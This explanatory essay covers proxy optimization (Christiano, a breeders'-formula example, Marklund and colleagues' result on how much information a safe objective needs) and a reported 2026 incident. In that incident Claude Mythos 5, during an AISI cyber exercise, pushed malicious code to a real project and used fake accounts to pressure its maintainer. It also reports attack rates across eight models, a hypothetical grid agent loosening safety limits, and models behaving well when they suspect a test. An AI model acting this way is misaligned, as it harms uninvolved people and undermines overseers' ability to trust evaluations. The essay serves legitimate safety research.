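The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that better optimization favors whatever people can easily measure. A city can test many ways to reduce reported crime and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works less well for preventing crime itself, because some crimes are never reported. Machine learning can search far more strategies than people can, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure.

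In the breeders' formula, progress equals selection intensity times accuracy times variation. Suppose one goal is measured with an accuracy of 0.9 and another with an accuracy of 0.3. Picking the best tenth of strategies, an intensity of 1.75, improves the first by 1.58 standard deviations and the second by 0.53. Picking the best hundredth, an intensity of 2.67, improves them by 2.40 and 0.80. Neither improvement comes at the other goal's expense, but the gap between them grows from 1.05 to 1.60. Firms and politicians who pursue the easily measured goal will then tend to beat those who pursue the other.

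People can repair a proxy when they notice what it leaves out. American dairy breeders, for example, added fertility to their index after cows had become less fertile. AI may make other neglected goods easier to measure. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while, but they become harder once the optimizer can influence the evidence people use to notice problems, such as crime reports or their own sense of being well informed. Until then, the loss may be only an ideal one, but it can become an actual loss if people lose the ability to correct the goal.

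### How much a designer must specify

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe when a very capable agent pursues it. In their setup, a designer scores every possible outcome in advance, without knowing which ones the agent can bring about. The agent then learns how the world works and picks the best-scoring plan.

In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, each is attainable with probability *p*, and the agent brings about the highest-ranked attainable one. It goes through about 1/*p* outcomes on average before it finds one, so the designer has to fill roughly that many of the top places with mostly safe outcomes. The information needed is at least

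(1/*p*) × *D*,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses. The first comes up "safe" as often as the designer requires, and the second as often as a randomly chosen outcome is safe.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the designer wants a 90% chance of a safe result, and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then 8.5 bits, and the objective needs at least 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte, roughly the text of two novels. A designer could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues reach a much more worrying conclusion because they suppose that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. They offer these figures as illustrations, not measurements. The danger the result suggests for real systems therefore depends mostly on how rare acceptable outcomes are among those an agent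 could bring about.

Slack offers no protection in this model, which has no shared budget. The agent does harm because its score carries too little information about the outcome it picks. For example, an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software might earn its reward for reducing outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could lower the count by loosening the safety limits that trigger them, which would raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that knew nothing about the grid would probably do little harm, because it would lack the skill to get a change accepted.

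The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world, and that the objective depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent produces them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents could instead keep learning what people want while working. They also note that developers usually stop training a model before they release it, so it isn't explicitly maximizing anything when people use it. It is an open question whether such models still behave as if they were maximizing something.

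### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran exercises in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

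The maintainer's interests were an omitted good that a weaker system could hardly have affected. A more capable system may understand such interests without reliably respecting them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 would respect them by replaying the situation in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, even though it usually answered, when they asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person. After they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

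The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it didn't. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
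| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons, if their written reasoning is a fair guide. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack was difficult in practice, and that obstacle shrinks as capability grows. OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack more often. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because an attack would be harmful or outside its task, which is better protection if it is genuine.

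According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training helped its newer models, but AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and newer Claude models did so much more often. The trend has continued. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema argues that Anthropic says little in its report on the model about how that awareness changed its behavior.

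The error may go the other way for GPT-6 Astra, which might attack less often if it believed the targets were real. In 89% of runs, it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. However, Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real people.

Attacks this serious seem to be rare outside such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for cases where Claude models had reached real outside systems. The search found four incidents, all from cybersecurity tests, and nothing else as severe. But a first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, so the model probably had no opportunity to do such harm in most of the other transcripts.

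Capability alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic, yet one never attempted an attack in AISI's scenarios and the other did so in about a third of runs. Even allowing for what each model suspected about the test, a gap that wide between equally capable models suggests that developers' training choices strongly affect which goods a model will sacrifice.
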